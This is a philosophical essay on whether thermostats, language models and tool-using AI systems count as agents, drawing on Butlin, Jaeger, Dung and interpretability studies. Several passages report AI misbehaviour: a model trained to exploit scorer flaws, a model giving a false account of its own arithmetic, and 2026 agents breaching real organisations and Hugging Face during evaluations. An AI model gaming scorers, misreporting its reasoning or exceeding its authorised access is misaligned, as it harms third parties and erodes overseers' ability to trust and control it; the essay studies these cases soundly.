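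## What the criteria say about AI systems

Engineers call many AI systems "agents" without meaning to take sides in disputes about behaviour. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe an AI system's agency as its capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. This account distinguishes a system that can book a flight from one that can only describe flights, but it depends on the assumption that booking the flight is something the system does.

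We can apply the criteria from earlier sections to a thermostat with the heating it controls, a language model that answers one question, and a language model that uses tools over many steps. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on text. It takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. A program picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In a tool-using system, another program carries out some of the model's output as commands to, for example, search the web or run code, and adds the results to the text before the model continues.

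| Criterion | Thermostat | Language model, one answer | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal cause (Dretske) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance (Frankfurt) | Corrects for disturbance, but the guidance may not be its own | Disputed | Corrects for setbacks, but the guidance may not be its own |
| Feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Yes, from the room | Only from its own words | Yes, from the results of its commands |
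| Selected function (Millikan) | Designed, not biological | From training, not biological | From training, not biological |
| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Living organism (Baum; Levitis and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Behaviour-space (Muszynski and Malaterre) | Simple, with stable parts and few inputs | Very complex, with many inputs; stability unclear | Very complex, with many inputs; stability unclear |

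### Where the verdicts are disputed

All three systems have internal causes, so that criterion does not distinguish them. Dretske's stricter criterion requires learning to have connected an internal state to an output because of what the state indicates. This excludes the thermostat, but Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that the requirement is still too weak. AlexNet, a program from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. If a pattern of activity inside it occurs when it receives a picture of a panda, training makes that pattern produce the label "panda" because the pattern indicates pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's requirement, even though it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. A language model can meet it in much the same way.

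Frankfurt's test is whether a system compensates for interference. If someone opens a window, a thermostat keeps the heating on for longer. If a tool-using model can't find a file where it expected one, it may search elsewhere. The missing file explains the setback but not the search, so the search looks purposive. A model answering a single question has less opportunity to correct itself, but if someone inserts a mistake halfway through its answer, it may correct the mistake or build on it. In each case we still have to decide who or what is guiding the behaviour. For the file search, it could be the model, the whole system or the user who set the task.

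Whether these systems have the right kind of function depends on whether only natural selection can provide it. Millikan's definition of behaviour mentions organisms, so it excludes all three systems. But Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback can also give something a function. Training keeps the weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't, much as selection keeps useful traits. However, something doesn't gain a function merely because its effects help it last. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it helps complex systems produce outcomes reliably.

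A language model's output can affect how long it survives, since a company may withdraw a model that customers dislike. But the model doesn't maintain itself as a bacterium does, because the company supplies the electricity, replaces broken chips and decides whether to keep the weights. People also keep a dairy cow alive for her milk, but her body makes its own cells from what she eats.

### What would have to stay stable

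Language models rank high in behaviour-space for complexity and inputs. Producing one answer involves billions of weights, and the answer can depend on every word of a long question. This puts a language model far above a thermostat on both axes, and perhaps above a spider. A system doesn't have to be alive to rank high on either axis. The stability of a language model's constituent entities is harder to judge, because it isn't clear what those entities are.

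If a language model's parts are its weights, a model with fixed weights is more stable than any animal. A conversation does not change the weights, whereas a spider's nerve cells change while it builds a web. If the parts are the temporary values the model computes from the text, they need not outlast the session. If they are pieces of hardware, one conversation may use several computers in turn, and those computers may also serve many other users.

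If a developer replaces the model in a tool-using system halfway through a long task but keeps the system's notes and files, the new model can read the notes and carry on, although every weight may be different. If the developer instead keeps the model and deletes the notes, the work may have to start again. The notes can therefore matter more to the continuity of the task than the weights do.

The stability axis helps to distinguish an animal's walk round a stone from a root's growth round it. If a model's weights stay fixed while it answers, answering is more like walking than growing. A tool-using system that writes new programs for itself or starts more copies of itself to share the work is more like the root.

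Butlin applies his theory to particular implementations of an algorithm, not to the algorithm itself, so on his account a model's weights, considered as a list of numbers, are not an agent. Running copies of the model could still be agents. Abel and colleagues argue that we have to choose where an agent's boundary lies, and their point is much stronger for these copies than for a bacterium, which builds its own membrane. If a user sets two copies to argue opposite sides of a case, no single goal fits both very well. This is a reason to treat each session, rather than the whole model, as the possible agent.

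### Goals of one's own

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) thinks that artificial "agents" do not maintain themselves and therefore only mimic agency. Like Barandiaran and his colleagues, he starts from the fact that a cell makes and maintains itself, so nobody has to give it the goal of staying alive. He thinks all organisms are agents in this sense, and that this kind of agency requires no thought or intention.

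An algorithm, by contrast, does not make the machine it runs on. People provide its instructions, its data and its measure of success, sometimes very indirectly. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm always acts on behalf of a real agent "or it does not act at all". He wants to drop the term "AI agent" and rename artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry". A tool-using model may decide to repair one file before it edits another, but he could say that this decision only serves a goal someone else supplied.

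*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) answers arguments of this kind by comparing programs with bacteria. A bacterium's state and the physical forces acting on it determine everything it does, so it follows rules just as a program does. Jaeger can accept this, because he agrees that organisms obey the laws of physics and thinks they differ from other things in how they are organised. The processes in a bacterium keep it in existence, whereas running a program does not build the computer it runs on.

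Jaeger has a harder time explaining why a goal that comes from outside cannot become the system's own. A lawyer acting for a client is still an agent, though Jaeger could reply that she also has goals of her own and can refuse the work. A honeybee that stings an intruder and dies raises the problem again. Jaeger says that most such sacrifices benefit the organism's relatives, so natural selection can explain them. The bee's goal then comes from its ancestors' history and not from its own upkeep. If that goal can still be the bee's own, Jaeger needs a further reason why a goal that came from training can never be a program's own. He might say that only something that maintains itself, as the bee does until it stings, can have goals at all, but that is the claim in dispute.

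### Learning what an action makes possible

Butlin does not require an agent to be alive. He compares AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. During training, AlexNet labels a picture and then receives the correct label. Its answer does not affect which picture comes next. DQN receives the screen image and the score, and its moves change what appears next. It never receives the correct move, so it has to learn which moves make it possible to score later.

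DQN learns by estimating *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move it adjusts the estimate according to an error:

error = *R* + γ·*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

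Suppose a player must open a gate, which earns nothing, and then walk through it, which earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program changes each estimate by half the error. In the first game, opening the gate produces no error. Walking through produces an error of 10, so the estimate for walking through rises to 5. In the second game, opening the gate produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Its estimate rises to 2.25 because opening the gate leads to walking through.

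Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. On his account, some of an agent's outputs result from learning that is sensitive to how those outputs affect later inputs and help the agent do well over a series of steps. The agent need not still be learning. DQN with frozen weights is still an agent, because its moves still come from that kind of learning. Fixed weights therefore do not count against a language model being an agent either.

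In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict text were not agents. Their predictions during training didn't affect what text came next, so they couldn't learn to exploit such effects. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, the kind of training DQN received, including for long tasks with tools. A model trained this way seems to meet his condition. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, Butlin later accepted that many language agents are agents. They include the characters in a simulated town, who used stored memories to decide what to do and organised a Valentine's Day party.

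Someone could record what DQN does in every situation and train another program to copy it, as AlexNet learned its labels. The copy might play exactly as DQN does, but Butlin says it would not be an agent because its history is different. This is an odd result, though he can reply that an account of agency should explain why a system does what it does. DQN opens the gate because opening it led to points, while the copy opens it because DQN opened it in the training examples. This difference is real, but someone who only wants to predict what the copy will do next can treat it exactly like DQN.

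### Agency in five dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung thinks no single condition can serve all the purposes we have for the concept of agency. He proposes five dimensions of agency, each of which comes in degrees.

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek or maintain certain states. At a higher level, the system also compares the expected value of different actions.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without someone else's intervention, and at a higher level to rely on what it has learned.
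- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human carrying out the effect.
- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to what an action makes possible later, and increases with how far ahead the system can plan.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung suggests that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and revise or endorse them, would be enough.

A thermostat meets the minimum for goal-directedness, since it brings the room back to a set temperature. It also seems to have more autonomy and efficacy than a language model that answers one question. The thermostat switches on the heating by itself when the room gets cold, whereas the language model responds only when asked and produces only text. But the language model may be better at planning, especially if it was trained with reinforcement learning. Dung says that one system is more of an agent overall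 only if it is at least equal on every dimension and ahead on at least one, so if the language model does plan better, neither system is more of an agent overall.

A model that uses tools ranks higher than the same model answering a single question, because it can change files or send messages and has far more opportunity to carry out long plans. Its autonomy may still be low. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) observes that even systems capable of long tasks usually start only in response to something external, such as a request or a schedule. Ferreira thinks a more proactive system would also have to judge whether anything needs doing and when it would be better to wait.

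Attaching tools to a model doesn't change its weights, so arguably it shouldn't make the model more of an agent. Kagan and colleagues similarly say that a person's brain doesn't lose capacity for agency when the body can't carry out its intended actions. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have less agency in one respect, but says they rank high on all the other dimensions. His answer is reasonable as a description of what the model and tools can do together, but it seems less suitable as a description of the model itself.

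Jaeger could also object that Dung assumes from the start that machines can be agents. Dung makes this assumption so that he can compare machines, but he accepts that research might show that only living matter can support agency. He also leaves open whether his dimensions describe what agency is or are just a useful way to compare systems. Even so, he thinks minimal goal-directedness depends on real patterns in a system's behaviour and not only on how someone interprets it.

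### Beliefs and desires that predict

Interpretationists such as Dennett attribute beliefs and desires to a system if doing so helps to explain its behaviour, whether or not anyone can find a particular belief inside it. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) base their argument about language models on this kind of predictive success.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first consider the opposite view, that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses and only transmit what people have written. They argue that a new sentence doesn't refute this view, because it can inherit its meaning from the human text used in training. New names are a bigger problem for it. Suppose a model writes a program, gives it a new name, and then uses that name to refer to it. No human author ever used that name for that program. If the model intends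 to refer to the program, that intention easily explains how the name got its meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think language models cannot plausibly have the intentions that literal meaning requires. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that if people produced similar text, we would assume they were acting for reasons. But we already know people have reasons, so this assumption may not carry over to a machine that learned from what people wrote.

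Another worry is that we can also explain a marionette's movements by its apparent desires. According to the slides on wellbeing, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini answer that something lacks mental states of its own if another being's beliefs and desires about each of its movements explain why it makes them. A puppeteer's beliefs explain what the marionette does, but no designer has beliefs about each sentence a language model will produce.

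This answers the objection about puppets, but it doesn't rule out imitation. A model trained on human writing may produce what a person who wanted to win a game would write, without wanting to win. We could test this with a game in which people nearly always make the same mistake. A model that imitates people should make the mistake too, while one that can play well and aims to win should avoid it. The result would not settle the question for every task, because a model might imitate people in one task and pursue a goal in another.

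### Looking inside a language model

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for evidence of a mind in the internal workings of language models as well as in what the models are disposed to do. They argue that these models meet important conditions from several theories of representation. If a model represents an outcome and uses that representation to choose its words, we have better reason to think it is doing more than producing one likely word after another.

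In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. They looked for "features", patterns of activity associated with particular words or ideas. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line ending with "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending with "green", which doesn't rhyme.

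When the researchers changed the represented word, the words leading up to it changed too, which is good evidence that the model was using the feature to plan. The explanation also covers changes the researchers made, as Hitchcock and Woodward require of a deep explanation. However, the researchers traced the steps through a simplified substitute for the model, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

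The explanation of the couplet includes the model's representation of where the line will end, so it supports the claim that the model was planning. Wilson and colleagues would welcome this kind of evidence because it traces what the model did to an internal state.

Planning a rhyme may still not be enough for agency. Butlin considered whether a language model could learn to choose a word by looking at which words might follow it. He argued that this would not be agency if it served only to make the next word more likely to be correct, and not to influence the model's later inputs. The couplet experiment shows that a model can look ahead, but not what kind of learning led it to do so.

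In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied a goal they had deliberately trained into a model. They gave the model documents about made-up flaws in the programs that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. The model also exploited some flaws that were covered only in the documents. A general tendency to seek high scores would explain this more easily than a collection of separate habits. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about its goal, and three of them discovered it, in part by examining the model's internal features.

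*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that studies of a model's internal workings cannot settle such questions without evidence from behaviour. Researchers call a feature "rabbit" because of the text that activates it and what the model does when they change it, and nobody could have recognised it as a plan from the model's internal numbers alone.

Looking inside a model can also show that its explanation of its own reasoning is wrong. The researchers at Anthropic asked Claude to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. On Dung's account, this counts against the model having reflected on its own reasons, at least in this case. We shouldn't conclude too much, however, since people also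 give mistaken explanations of how they reached a decision.

### Two descriptions of the same incident

In 2026, models from several laboratories took actions that people had not authorised. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In a separate incident that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

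One account refers to a mistake in setting up a test and the other to what the agents were trying to do, but we can explain a single incident in both ways. The configuration explains why a system could reach something outside the test, much as the wiring in Dretske's example explains why a thermostat opens a garage door. The goal explains why the system did one thing there rather than another. The same goal might have led to nothing harmful if the test had been set up properly. The results of the mistake might also have been different if the system had had another goal.

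People can therefore use either description without disagreeing about whether the system was an agent. A zoo can explain an escape by an unlocked gate and still say that the tiger was looking for food. But a claim about what a system was trying to do needs separate evidence. An agent that wants the answers should stop once it has them, while one that wants to understand the scorer should keep investigating. If both goals predict everything the agent did, its behaviour doesn't show which goal it had, which is the same problem Taylor had with the torpedo that followed a decoy.

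### Responsibility and moral status

Saying that an agent was trying to do something may suggest that it is to blame. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, are willing to attribute agency to an algorithmic system, but say that this "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". Similarly, we can say that a dog chased the postman and still hold its owner responsible.

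Ferreira distinguishes the person on whose behalf a system acts from its owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. The person who authorised the system to act is responsible for what it does, as long as that authority lasts. If nobody holds such authority, the owner is responsible. When a system goes beyond its authority, people may agree to call it an agent and still disagree about how much blame belongs to the user, the owner and the developer.

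It might matter more if an AI system could itself deserve praise or blame. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada asks whether an agent built on reinforcement learning can be genuinely responsible for what it does. Responsibility requires more than the minimal agency that Butlin describes, since nobody would blame DQN for losing a game even though it learns which moves lead to points.

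Agency may also affect how we should treat AI systems. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but several philosophers have expressed sympathy for the idea that some form of agency would be enough. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) uses the term "robust agency" for a demanding kind of agency, and identifies plausible routes by which AI systems might soon have it, including work on planning, memory and reasoning about one's own situation.

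Dung doesn't commit to the view that agency is enough, but he uses his dimensions to make that view more precise. A system without goals has no interests based on agency. Having a goal is not sufficient, because the thermostat has one in his minimal sense and we do not wrong it by interfering with that goal. Planning could give a system interests in its future, and having such interests may be part of why death is bad for a person. Reflecting on its goals and endorsing them might make those goals matter to the system in a morally relevant way.

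According to the slides, Butlin doubts that the goals of existing language agents are desires. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on any radio he can but sees nothing good in doing so. His state reliably makes him act, but it doesn't seem to be a desire in the ordinary sense. Butlin thinks desires normally belong to a more coherent set of concerns, which a person acquires and revises over time. The characters in the simulated town could change their plans, but their designers fixed their goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give more weight to how such characters use their goals to work out what to do, and conclude that the characters may well have desires and wellbeing.

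Neither side in this dispute makes consciousness part of the definition of agency, so a system could meet either definition by having goals, making long plans and even revising its reasons, and this would not by itself imply that it feels anything. Dung thinks it is an empirical question whether any unconscious system could rank highest on all five of his dimensions. If consciousness is necessary for some of these abilities, strong evidence of agency would also be evidence of consciousness. If it is not, someone who thinks moral status requires sentience would need separate evidence that the system can feel pleasure or pain.
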